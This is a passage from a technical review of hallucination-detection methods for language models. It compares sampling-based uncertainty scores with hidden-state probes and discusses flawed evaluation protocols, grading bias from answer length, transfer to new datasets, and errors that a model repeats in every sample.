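| Logistic regression, listed as a semantic entropy probe | 0.724 | 0.900 | 0.695 | 0.863 | 0.850 |

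For the three smaller models, SAPLMA and the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT score within 0.02 of each other. MIND scores higher than SelfCheckGPT on four of the five models and lower on Llama 3.1 8B. On the smallest model, the 95% intervals overlap (0.829 to 0.863 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.846 to 0.876 for MIND), so even the better probe is not clearly ahead there.

The gap is much wider on the 70-billion-parameter model. The best sampling method, which averages the likelihoods of the samples, scored 0.760, and SAPLMA scored 0.871. A larger model may repeat more of its remaining errors in every sample, which would hurt sampling methods but not probes. However, this result comes from one model on one dataset, and Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked equally well on models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

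Self-evaluation competes strongly with both families on the two largest models. It came within 0.013 of SAPLMA without any training. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True), a related method, seemed to improve with model size, and suggested it might become more competitive for very capable models.

Semantic entropy does much worse here than in other studies, and Li and colleagues' implementation may be the main reason. They weighted each sample by a softmax of its sequence log-likelihood. If they did not first divide the log-likelihoods by length, short samples get most of the weight. Suppose one sample is a single word with a log-likelihood of −1 and another is a sentence with a different meaning and a log-likelihood of −8. The first gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so the entropy is about 0.007, even though the samples disagree. Weighting them equally would give 0.69. They also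 used only five samples. SelfCheckGPT is therefore the better representative of sampling methods in this benchmark.

Several of the probes were also at a disadvantage because they used the last available layer by default, and a middle layer usually works better. This may partly explain why the logistic regression's scores ranged from 0.695 to 0.900.

The probes had a larger lead on TruthfulQA. Averaged over the five models, SAPLMA scored 0.788, SelfCheckGPT 0.659 and semantic entropy 0.570. Sampling methods would be expected to do worse here, because a model may repeat a common misconception in every sample. But the test set for the 3-billion-parameter model had only 154 answers, and SAPLMA's 95% interval for that model was 0.676 to 0.820.

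Weak detectors also look slightly better than they should. Li and colleagues used the test labels to choose the direction of each score, so a detector that ranked answers backwards was evaluated on the reversed ranking. On 154 answers split evenly between right and wrong, a random score evaluated this way would average about 0.54. Semantic entropy scored 0.570 on TruthfulQA, which is not far above that.

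Another problem with averaging over datasets is that some scores may rest on very little data. Every Qwen3-8B score on HotpotQA is a multiple of 1/128, to within rounding, which suggests that the scores are based on just 64 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, since a tie counts as half a pair. Yet HotpotQA makes up an eighth of that model's average for question answering, and SAPLMA's score of 0.953 on it raises the average noticeably.

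### Ready-made answers and sampling scores at chance

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports the most lopsided comparison. It tested quantised versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which store each weight in only four bits so that the models fit on a consumer graphics card. It used four datasets of 400 items each: TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA, FEVER (claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes) and a synthetic set of simple facts.

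On HaluEval-QA, linear probes scored 0.997 or 0.998 for all three models. Across all four datasets, they scored at least 0.904. The sampling methods were EigenScore with ten samples and two versions of self-consistency with five samples, one comparing exact strings and the other comparing sentence embeddings. None of them scored above 0.541 on any dataset.

Aiersilan attributes the difference to the protocol. The datasets supplied the answers, usually one right and one wrong for each question. The probes read the hidden state after the supplied answer. The sampling methods received only the question, generated new answers and measured how much these varied. Their scores give some information about the question but can't be used to tell which of the two supplied answers is wrong.

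It is easy to check that this produces chance performance. Let $u_i$ be the uncertainty score for question $i$, and let each of $n$ questions appear once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Both copies get the score $u_i$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\mathbf{1}(u_i > u_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(u_i = u_j)\right] = \frac{1}{2}.$$

For any two different questions, the terms for $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ add up to 1. Each question paired with itself is a tie and adds one half. So the total is always $n^2/2$, however well the score measures the model's uncertainty.

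For example, suppose a model always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France but splits evenly between two cities when asked for the capital of Kazakhstan. Semantic entropy is 0 for the first question and 0.69 for the second, as it should be. If we then supply one right and one wrong answer to each question, both answers to a question get the same score. The wrong answer about Kazakhstan scores above the right one about France, but the wrong answer about France scores below the right one about Kazakhstan. The right and wrong answers to the same question tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

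The published scores fit this explanation reasonably well. They are not all exactly 0.5, but some variation is expected if the samples for the two copies of a question were drawn separately. With 400 evenly split items, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 0.03, and most of the scores lie within two standard errors of 0.5. The lowest, 0.425, is about 2.6 standard errors below 0.5. It comes from FEVER, where the proof doesn't strictly apply because the items are separate claims rather than two answers to one question.

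Exact-match self-consistency had a second problem, which would have remained under any protocol. Samples could be up to 64 tokens long, and two samples of that length rarely match word for word. Nearly every question therefore gets the same minimum score, and tied scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

The protocol rules out only sampling scores that depend on the question alone, such as semantic entropy, the vote share and EigenScore. An agreement score can still separate the two supplied answers, because it compares the samples with the answer being judged. Aiersilan did not test such a score, so the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that probing is "more effective" than sampling in this regime, even for ready-made answers. Aiersilan does warn that the result is not a limitation of sampling in general.

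HaluEval-QA offers a useful check because Li and colleagues used the same question set and Llama model but had the model write its own answers. Both studies gave the model a relevant passage, so neither result concerns recall from memory.

| Method, Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval-QA | Ready-made answers (Aiersilan) | The model's own answers (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy probe | 0.998 | 0.856 |
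| Similarity-based agreement | 0.489 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 0.529 | 0.703 |

The probe's lead over similarity-based agreement shrinks from 0.51 to 0.04. The two studies also differ in quantisation, layer, sample count, temperature and agreement score. Li and colleagues compared the main answer with the samples, while Aiersilan compared the samples with one another. But these differences are unlikely to explain such a large change in both directions, and the proof predicts the change in sampling's performance.

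The change in the probe's results needs a different explanation, possibly that ready-made wrong answers differ from right ones in ways unrelated to what the model knows. In HaluEval, for example, other language models wrote the wrong answers, and the probe may be detecting their style. Another of Aiersilan's results makes this a serious possibility. In Llama's first layer, a single number that describes how widely the last token's attention is spread separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.941. Aiersilan interprets this as attention concentrating on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer. But a first layer can also register length and wording, and the study has no baseline that uses only these.

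Selecting the layer adds a smaller bias. Aiersilan reports the layer with the highest average AUROC on the held-out answers, and each test split had only 80 answers. At an AUROC of 0.91, the standard error for a test of that size is about 0.03, so picking the best of 29 or 33 layers will raise the reported score somewhat.

### How marking and answer length change the ranking

The marks for correctness can favour one family of estimators over another. Liu and colleagues marked a TriviaQA answer as correct if its Rouge-1 score was at least 0.3. Rouge-1 measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. In its common form it combines precision $P$, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

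$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". Recall is 1 but precision is 1/6, so $F$ is 0.29 and the rule marks a correct answer as wrong. If the reference is "KRAS G12C" and the model writes "KRAS G12D", half of the words match, so $F$ is 0.5 and the rule marks the confabulation about sotorasib as correct.

The marking rule penalises long answers when the references are short, so its errors can raise an estimator's AUROC, whereas random errors would pull every estimator towards 0.5. For example, if half of 100 answers are short and half are long, and 80% of each half are correct, length doesn't predict error and its AUROC is 0.5. If the rule marks all the long answers wrong and marks the short ones accurately, 60 answers are marked wrong, of which 50 are long, and 40 are marked correct, all of them short. The AUROC of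 answer length then rises to 0.92.

Any estimator that tends to rise with length will falsely appear to succeed in this way. The summed negative log-probability of an answer rises with length directly. Estimates from entailment-based clustering may rise indirectly, since long answers contain more details that can differ. A probe can benefit most, because it trains on the faulty marks and can learn any feature of the text that predicts them. This could partly explain why, in Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 2, the classifiers with hidden states did unusually well and the untrained scores did unusually badly.

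Two studies from 2025 found this problem in practice. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues compared word-overlap marks with human judgements and with marks from a language model acting as judge. Several established detectors lost much of their apparent performance when the judge replaced word overlap, and simple rules based on answer length could rival complex detectors. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Golinski and colleagues proved that a bias shared by the estimator and the marking rule distorts AUROC rankings. Of the marking methods they tested, language-model judges were the least affected by length.

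A language-model judge is therefore a better choice, but it still depends on the reference answers and may reject a correct answer that they don't cover. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their marks as scalable labels and not as certified judgements of fact. Farquhar and colleagues checked their automatic marking against human evaluations, which is a more convincing safeguard.

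### Reasoning before the answer

Most of these comparisons had the model answer factual questions directly. Reasoning before answering changes the evidence available to both sampling-based methods and probes. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of existing hallucination detectors with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made hallucinations less frequent but tended to make the detectors less effective.

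Suppose a model is unsure whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and its reasoning ends with "so the capital must be Sydney". When it then states its final answer, "Sydney" has a probability close to 1, so the token probabilities of that answer no longer show the earlier doubt. A probe that reads only the hidden state at the last token may also miss the doubt, since the preceding text already states an answer.

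Sampling can avoid this loss if each sample starts again from the question, because some chains will then end in Sydney and others in Canberra. If the software instead keeps one chain and resamples only the final answer, almost every sample will agree. Two studies that both report "five samples" could therefore be measuring different things.

In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues told the models to think step by step on maths problems, which gives some indication of how reasoning changes the ranking. On GSM8K, SelfCheckGPT and SAPLMA were almost level for Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.833 and 0.830. For Qwen3 8B, SAPLMA scored 0.832 and SelfCheckGPT 0.651. For Qwen3 14B, SAPLMA fell to 0.601, below several sampling scores, while MIND reached 0.709. These differences may be due to mathematics as much as to reasoning, so they don't establish how reasoning changes the ranking for factual answers.

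### What a fair comparison requires

The sampling method and the probe should score the same answer, written by the model under test. If researchers use ready-made answers instead, they need a sampling score that compares the samples with the supplied answer, and they need to show that length and style alone do not separate right answers from wrong ones.

Both kinds of method should be implemented well. For sampling, this means drawing about ten answers at a stated temperature, comparing them by meaning, and reporting both entropy and an answer-specific agreement score. For a probe, it means choosing the layer and the regularization penalty on separate validation questions and training on enough marked answers. Training set sizes differ widely across the studies above. Aiersilan trained on 280 examples per dataset and Farquhar and colleagues on 400, while Li and colleagues had about 5,900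 for TriviaQA but far fewer for their smallest datasets. Plotting AUROC against the number of training examples would show whether a probe that performs worse than sampling is limited by the information in the hidden states or by too few examples.

A probe also has access to hidden states and marked answers, which semantic entropy lacks, and most comparisons don't separate these two advantages. Liu and colleagues' classifier on token probabilities is a good control because it is trained on marked answers but doesn't use hidden states. Another control is a classifier trained on the samples in the same way. Xue and colleagues tried this in their tests of agreement scores and gained little, which suggests that marked answers alone would not improve sampling methods much. Comparisons should also include perplexity and self-evaluation, because a method that needs ten samples or thousands of marked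 answers should at least beat them.

Researchers should grade the answers with a judge they have checked against human graders, and report the AUROC of answer length alongside the other results. If length alone scores well above 0.5, they should compare the estimators again among answers of similar length.

The test also has to be large enough to detect the difference in question. On the smallest Llama model, Li and colleagues' 95% intervals extended about 0.02 either side of the score with 1,964 TriviaQA answers, and 0.07 to 0.09 with 154 TruthfulQA answers. A lead of 0.03 could therefore be real on TriviaQA but would mean little on TruthfulQA. Since both estimators rate the same answers, a better check is an interval for the difference between their scores, which researchers can calculate by repeatedly resampling the test questions and recalculating both scores each time.

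## Results on unfamiliar questions

Most of the studies above trained and tested their probes on questions from the same dataset. In practice, users' questions will involve subjects, phrasings and answer formats that were missing from the probe's training data. This difference between training and use is called distribution shift.

In the earlier example, a probe that detected only the topic had an AUROC of 0.81 because the model was right far more often about geography than about chemistry. If users then ask about obscure rivers and basic chemistry, so that the two accuracies swap, the probe's AUROC falls to 0.19. Its weights still give every chemistry answer a higher error score than any geography answer, although the chemistry answers are now more often right.

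A sampling-based score is computed from fresh samples for each question, without any weights fitted to answers marked right or wrong. If the model is unsure of an answer, its samples will tend to vary. This is why Farquhar and colleagues' probe did worse on a new question set but semantic entropy did not.

However, sampling can work better in some domains than others. Disagreement between samples predicts error less well where questions have many valid answers or where the model repeats its mistakes, and an entailment model may misjudge technical terms. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured semantic entropy on factual claims from eight domains. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, its AUROC ranged from 0.57 for claims about artworks to 0.73 for films. The standard errors were 0.03 to 0.04, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

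### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues tried to make probes more robust by changing what the probes predict. A semantic entropy probe uses the hidden state of one answer to predict whether ten samples would have disagreed. They reasoned that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so it should be easier to extract from hidden states than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model.

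For each training question, the model writes a greedy answer, and the software saves the model's hidden state. The model then samples ten more answers at temperature 1, and the software computes their discrete semantic entropy. Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for full-sentence answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question.

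The probe is a logistic regression, so the entropies first have to become two classes, high and low. Kossen and colleagues chose the threshold $\gamma$ that leaves the least variation within the two classes:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma}\left[\sum_{H_j < \gamma}(H_j - \bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \geq \gamma}(H_j - \bar H_{\text{high}})^2\right].$$

Here $H_j$ is the semantic entropy of question $j$, and the barred terms are the average entropies of the two classes. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.8 and 2.3. Splitting between 0.9 and 1.8 gives a total of 0.55, while the next best split, between 0.3 and 0.9, gives 1.05. The first three questions therefore count as low and the last two as high. Splitting the questions into equal halves worked almost as well. Early tests with graded labels brought no improvement.

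Kossen and colleagues tested probes at two token positions, the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. For short answers, probes at the end of the answer predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes at the end of the question did slightly worse.

Some of the highest scores came from a shortcut. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because few different answers are possible. With Llama 2 7B, a probe could probably reach a high AUROC just by detecting these questions.

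To check that the probe responds to uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the TriviaQA source passages it normally doesn't see. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe had never trained on questions with passages.

The experiment has two weaknesses. In their appendix, Kossen and colleagues report that the same model has an accuracy of 64.8% on TriviaQA without passages, but they do not explain why its accuracy is only 26% in this experiment. They also left out the irrelevant-text control that Kadavath and colleagues used for P(IK), so the probe may have reacted partly to the longer prompt.

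### Semantic entropy probes and accuracy probes compared

Kossen and colleagues then used both accuracy probes and semantic entropy probes to predict whether answers were correct. They tested five models on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds of probe performed almost equally well. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of accuracy probes to 0.028 in favour of semantic entropy probes.

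On unfamiliar datasets, semantic entropy probes did better than the other probe in all six combinations of model and answer length. The lead was largest for Mistral-7B, at 0.105, and smallest for one of the two Llama 2 70B settings, at 0.022. Each lead was more than twice its standard error, though every average covers only four datasets. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples did better than both probes.

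The paper is inconsistent about how these tests divided the data. According to the main text and the appendix, each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other three. Two figure captions instead describe training on three datasets and testing on the fourth. The appendix describes the procedure step by step and states that it applies to the bar charts and tables, so the leads above come from probes trained on a single dataset. The captions are for plots of individual layers, but they are probably wrong too, because the main text cites one of those plots for the single-dataset procedure.

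Training on one dataset is a hard test because the probe cannot learn which patterns recur in other datasets. The lead over the accuracy probe might shrink if that probe were trained on three datasets.

The probes in the average results also used different layers. For Mistral-7B, the semantic entropy probe read the last five layers and the accuracy probe read five middle layers, because those had worked best on familiar questions. This difference could explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because semantic entropy probes also transferred better in the layer-by-layer results for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B. The penalty on large weights, which Kossen and colleagues left at the software's default, may also have contributed. For Mistral-7B, each probe had 20,480 inputs from five layers but only 2,000 training examples, and Lee and colleagues later found that a much stronger penalty helps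 accuracy probes.

*ICR Probe* (2025) casts doubt on whether the advantage is general. It tested three probes on unseen datasets, and AUROC fell by 11.67% for semantic entropy probes, 10.18% for Azaria and Mitchell's accuracy probe and 8.61% for its own method, which tracks how hidden states change between layers. The difference between the first two figures is small, and a smaller drop does not always mean a higher final score. But if semantic entropy transferred much better than correctness, its probes should have lost clearly less than the accuracy probe.

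Semantic entropy probes also need no marked answers, so an operator can train one on questions from the new domain as soon as users start asking them. These transfer tests don't measure that advantage. Kossen and colleagues propose training on large amounts of unlabelled text, but they did not try it.

### Which inputs survive a change of dataset

Published probes differ in their inputs, training data and marking rules all at once, so it is hard to tell which choice helps with transfer. Srey and colleagues varied these choices one at a time. They used five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets in three answer formats:

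- TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA require short factual answers.
- BoolQ and StrategyQA require a yes or no.
- ARC and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice.

Each dataset supplied about 1,000 questions, 80% of which were used for training. The study compared 19 kinds of input to the probe, drawn from hidden states, token probabilities, attention, and combinations of these. Attention determines how much weight a model gives earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The lookback ratio, one of the attention inputs, compares the weight on the prompt with the weight on the answer so far.

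The table shows AUROC for six of the inputs. The first column is the average across all five models, but the transfer results are for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B alone, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

| Input to a linear probe | Same dataset, five models | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Hidden states averaged over all tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
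| Hidden state at the last token and last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Internal variance (three numbers) | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Token entropy | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

A hidden-state probe trained on one dataset of short factual questions keeps most of its accuracy on another such dataset, but it loses most of its advantage over chance on multiple-choice questions. For factual question answering, changing the answer format may therefore reduce a probe's accuracy more than changing the subject.

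Internal variance transferred best to new formats. It reduces the inputs of Srey and colleagues' earlier detector to three numbers per answer, two for variation between layers and one for token entropy. A probe with only three inputs has little room to learn the peculiarities of a dataset. Internal variance's lead may not extend to other models. With Gemma 3 12B, such compact inputs also tended to hold up better than hidden states, but their ranking changed and none was best throughout. Each transfer result comes from a single run.

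A trained probe can do worse than chance on a new dataset. For example, a linear probe that takes just token entropy as input can learn only whether high entropy indicates right or wrong answers, and where to put the threshold. If that relationship is reversed in the new dataset, so is the ranking, and an AUROC of 0.60 becomes 0.40. Srey and colleagues observed such reversals with single measures of variation between layers. An untrained score avoids this problem because researchers fix its direction in advance.

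More flexible classifiers did not help. A small neural network improved some of the weaker inputs on familiar data but generally made transfer worse.

### How many labels a probe needs

Srey and colleagues also varied the number of marked answers. With Qwen3-8B, probes reached useful accuracy after about 128 to 256 marked answers, and adding more improved accuracy only modestly. Farquhar and colleagues used 400, which should have been enough by that standard, so a lack of marked answers may not explain their probe's low scores.

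Labels help mainly in the domain they come from. In a second experiment, Srey and colleagues trained probes on the last hidden state for claims from Qwen-written biographies. They tested the probes on other claims from the same set and on claims from eight other sets.

| Marked biography claims | AUROC on the same set | Average AUROC on eight other sets |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.648 | 0.581 |
| 128 | 0.724 | 0.608 |
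| 256 | 0.782 | 0.620 |

Quadrupling the number of labels raised the probe's score by 0.134 on the set of biographies it was trained on, but by only 0.039 on the eight other sets. One of those eight also consisted of biographies, of different people and with a slightly different prompt, and the probe with 256 labels scored only 0.647 on it. Some of the apparent loss may be due to a difference in grading, because the judge had reference evidence for the first set of biographies but not for the other sets.

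### Long answers in new domains

The same experiment tested whether a probe trained only on standard question sets could work on longer text without new labels. Three models wrote texts on 500 people, places, works and events. A language model split each text into single claims, and a second one graded them. The experiment compared the trained probes with untrained scores and with two sampling methods that used five samples each. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight sets of claims.

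| Estimator | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore, five samples | 0.585 | 0.554 | 0.614 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Probe on internal variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Probe on the ten highest token probabilities at each layer | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.609 |

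No class of method scored best throughout. The top few scores for each model are hard to separate because the standard errors are about 0.01, and the order also changed from domain to domain. The last hidden state was more clearly a weak input, coming last or second to last for every model in the table after scoring about 0.82 on familiar questions.

Srey and colleagues conclude that pretrained probes are a practical starting point when no labels are available in the new domain. Their untrained baselines weaken this conclusion, because token entropy, one of the three inputs to internal variance, scored at least as well on its own as the trained probe for all three models. Sampling may also perform better than the table suggests, since Li and Du found that increasing the number of samples from five to ten noticeably raised AUROC on short answers.

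### Attempts to make probes transfer

One proposed remedy is to add inputs whose meaning should not depend on the dataset. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, call these data-agnostic features. For short answers, they used the average and maximum, across the answer's tokens, of each token's negative log-probability and of the entropy of the distribution it came from. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities of the four options and their entropy. They gave a random forest these four or five numbers together with the 4,096 entries of a middle-layer hidden state.

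The tests used Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B, both from 2023, on six datasets covering factual questions, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. The extra features raised the probe's accuracy in 33 of 36 transfers. The table shows AUROC when the test questions came from TriviaQA.

| Model and training data | Hidden state only | With data-agnostic features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained on SQuAD | 0.669 | 0.782 |
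| Llama 2 7B, trained on Winogrande | 0.565 | 0.634 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on SQuAD | 0.718 | 0.780 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on Winogrande | 0.592 | 0.609 |

With hidden states alone, probes trained on TriviaQA itself scored 0.796 for Llama 2 and 0.820 for Mistral. Adding the data-agnostic features therefore recovered most of the loss when Llama 2's probe was trained on SQuAD, but little of it when Mistral's was trained on Winogrande, a set of commonsense puzzles. The hidden states may contribute little to the best of these results, since Liu and colleagues' best untrained score from token probabilities had already reached 0.773 for the same model and dataset. Training a classifier on the data-agnostic features alone would help test this.

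Ha and Vo call their results inconclusive. They expected the extra features to help most after they cut the hidden state from 4,096 entries to the 300 most correlated with correctness. The features often did, but in only three of nine transfers for Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. Ha and Vo also measured how much each input affected the predictions. On SWAG, a commonsense dataset, Llama 2's probe relied more on some hidden-state entries than on the new features, which suggests that it had not learned to use the inputs that were supposed to transfer.

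Another option is to train probes on several datasets. Ha and Vo describe earlier work in which probes trained on a wide mix of tasks transferred fairly well, but this required labels for every task. Their own smaller test shows that variety alone is not enough. Adding Winogrande to the SQuAD training data lowered the AUROC for Llama 2 on TriviaQA from 0.669 to 0.659. They also describe a method that adds a question to the prompt asking whether a statement is correct, which is meant to separate truth from topic in the hidden state. That method transferred well between topics, but it was tested only on true-or-false statements.

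### Noisy labels or features tied to one dataset

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for why accuracy probes transfer badly. One is that correctness labels come from outside the model and can be noisy, which makes them harder to predict from hidden states. The other is that a probe learns features that predict correctness only in its training data, such as a subject in which the model is weak.

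The evidence offered for the first explanation is that probes predict semantic entropy more accurately than correctness, even on familiar questions. But correctness would be harder to predict even with perfect labels. If a model splits its probability between two answers, its hidden state may encode that split without encoding which answer is true.

Random label noise also doesn't explain when the gap appears, because it should weaken accuracy probes on familiar questions too, and there the two kinds of probe nearly tied. In *ICR Probe*, semantic entropy probes, which are trained without correctness labels, lost slightly more performance than accuracy probes.

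Multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test because the software marks an answer by comparing two letters. In Ha and Vo's results for Llama 2, a probe trained on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, scored 0.718 on MMLU, while a probe trained on SWAG scored only 0.547 on the same questions. Both datasets have four options per question and hardly any room for marking errors, so the lower score must come mainly from what the probe learned.

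Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that the type of task was one such feature in RAGTruth. In this dataset, a model answers questions, summarises text or turns structured data into prose (data-to-text), with the source material in the prompt. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's data-to-text responses, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A rule that flagged every data-to-text response and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.704 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. A linear probe could also identify the data-to-text task perfectly from the hidden state, so a detector could easily learn the same rule.

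Dubanowska and colleagues trained classifiers on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. Logistic regression scored 0.514, and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.552. RAGTruth tests faithfulness to a supplied text, so these figures do not directly measure transfer between questions answered from memory.

The geometry of hidden states also points to features tied to one dataset. Lee and colleagues found that the mean-shift directions of different datasets were roughly at right angles. Suppose a probe scores answers from dataset B along the direction $\delta_A$ learned on dataset A. The difference between the average scores of wrong and correct answers is then

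$$\delta_A \cdot \mu^B_{\text{wrong}} - \delta_A \cdot \mu^B_{\text{correct}} = \delta_A \cdot \delta_B.$$

This is zero for directions at right angles, so wrong and correct answers get the same average score and the ranking will usually be close to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the directions differ because the datasets contain different kinds of hallucination, such as popular misconceptions and unsupported dialogue replies. If that is right, a probe needs examples of each kind. But the answers were prewritten, so the directions may also reflect how each dataset's wrong answers were written.

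Labels still matter when their errors are systematic. Srey and colleagues checked word-overlap labels against a human's labels. The two agreed for 95% of answers on PopQA but only 55% on SciQ. A probe trained on the SciQ word-overlap labels would partly learn the errors of the word-overlap method, which are tied to that dataset. Probes trained on a language-model judge's labels did better than those trained on word-overlap labels, but the same judge appears to have labelled the test answers too, which would favour the probes trained on its labels.

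*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* (2025) reports the most encouraging result for careful labelling. It used web searches to label which names and other entities in a model's long answers were fabricated. Simple probes trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.90 with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, although they were trained only on entities, which shows that a probe can carry over to a very different task. The result does not isolate the benefit of accurate labels, because these labels also came from long answers and marked the exact tokens at fault.

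## Errors that the model repeats in every sample

Sampling methods avoid the transfer problems of accuracy probes, but they work only if wrong answers vary between samples. Tan and colleagues give two examples of self-consistent errors, where the wrong answer stays the same. When asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, a model answered aluminium in every sample, although the correct answer is magnesium. When asked which phase the moon is in when the Earth is between the moon and the sun, it answered new moon instead of full moon. They found blogs that call aluminium the lightest structural metal, so the first error may come from the training data. The second looks like a confusion between two related concepts. Tan and colleagues could not confirm either explanation without seeing the training data.

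When ten samples all mean "aluminium" and that answer is wrong, the agreement score is 1, semantic entropy is 0 and EigV counts one meaning. The scores are the same when ten samples all correctly name Paris as the capital of France, so no threshold on them can accept the correct answer and reject the wrong one.

### How repeated errors limit AUROC

AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, so each kind of error contributes in proportion to its share. If a share $s$ of the errors is self-consistent, then

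$$\text{AUROC} = (1-s)A + sB,$$

where $A$ is the AUROC on inconsistent errors and $B$ the AUROC on self-consistent ones. If the scores of self-consistent errors are distributed like those of correct answers, $B$ is 0.5 and the total is

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-s)A + 0.5s.$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $A = 0.9$, this gives 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78. Even perfect detection of the other errors would give only 0.85.

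$B$ can also be below 0.5, because some correct answers vary between samples. Suppose semantic entropy is zero for every self-consistent error but for only 90% of correct answers. A self-consistent error then ties with a randomly chosen correct answer 90% of the time and scores lower the other 10%, so $B$ is 0.45.

### How the share changes with model size

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error on TriviaQA for nine instruction-tuned models from 2024. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts, and the last column uses the formula above with $A = 0.9$.

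| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Share self-consistent | AUROC if $A = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% | 0.82 |
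| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% | 0.78 |

Tan and colleagues describe the number of self-consistent errors as stable or even rising with model size, but on TriviaQA it climbs steeply among the smallest models and then levels off or falls. The smallest models may have few such errors because they rarely give any answer 15 times in a row. The share of errors that are self-consistent, rather than their number, limits AUROC. This share rises with each increase in size because larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, which are the ones sampling can catch.

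The rising share of repeated errors explains only part of the poor results for sampling on large models. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC 0.20 lower on TriviaQA with Llama 3.3 70B than with Llama 3.1 8B. A rise in the share from 21% to 32% would lower AUROC by about 0.04, so most of that drop probably has other causes.

The number of errors that count as self-consistent fell steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten, so taking more than 15 samples would probably change little. Temperature matters more. If a wrong one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 and the only alternative has 0.2, all 15 samples would give the wrong answer about 4% of the time. At temperature 0.5, which Tan and colleagues used, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 samples would give it about 40% of the time.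 A higher temperature would therefore reveal some of these errors, but it would also make correct answers vary more.

### Four kinds of detector

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. They built one set of answers in which all the errors were self-consistent and another in which all were inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of errors and an equal number of correct answers, so the probes had equally large training sets. Llama 3.1 70B marked the answers, and a manual check of 300 found one disagreement.

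Semantic entropy used ten samples. The token-probability score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and P(True) came from prompting the model to say whether its answer was correct. The probe was Azaria and Mitchell's network, applied to the last token at the layer that did best on validation data. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models.

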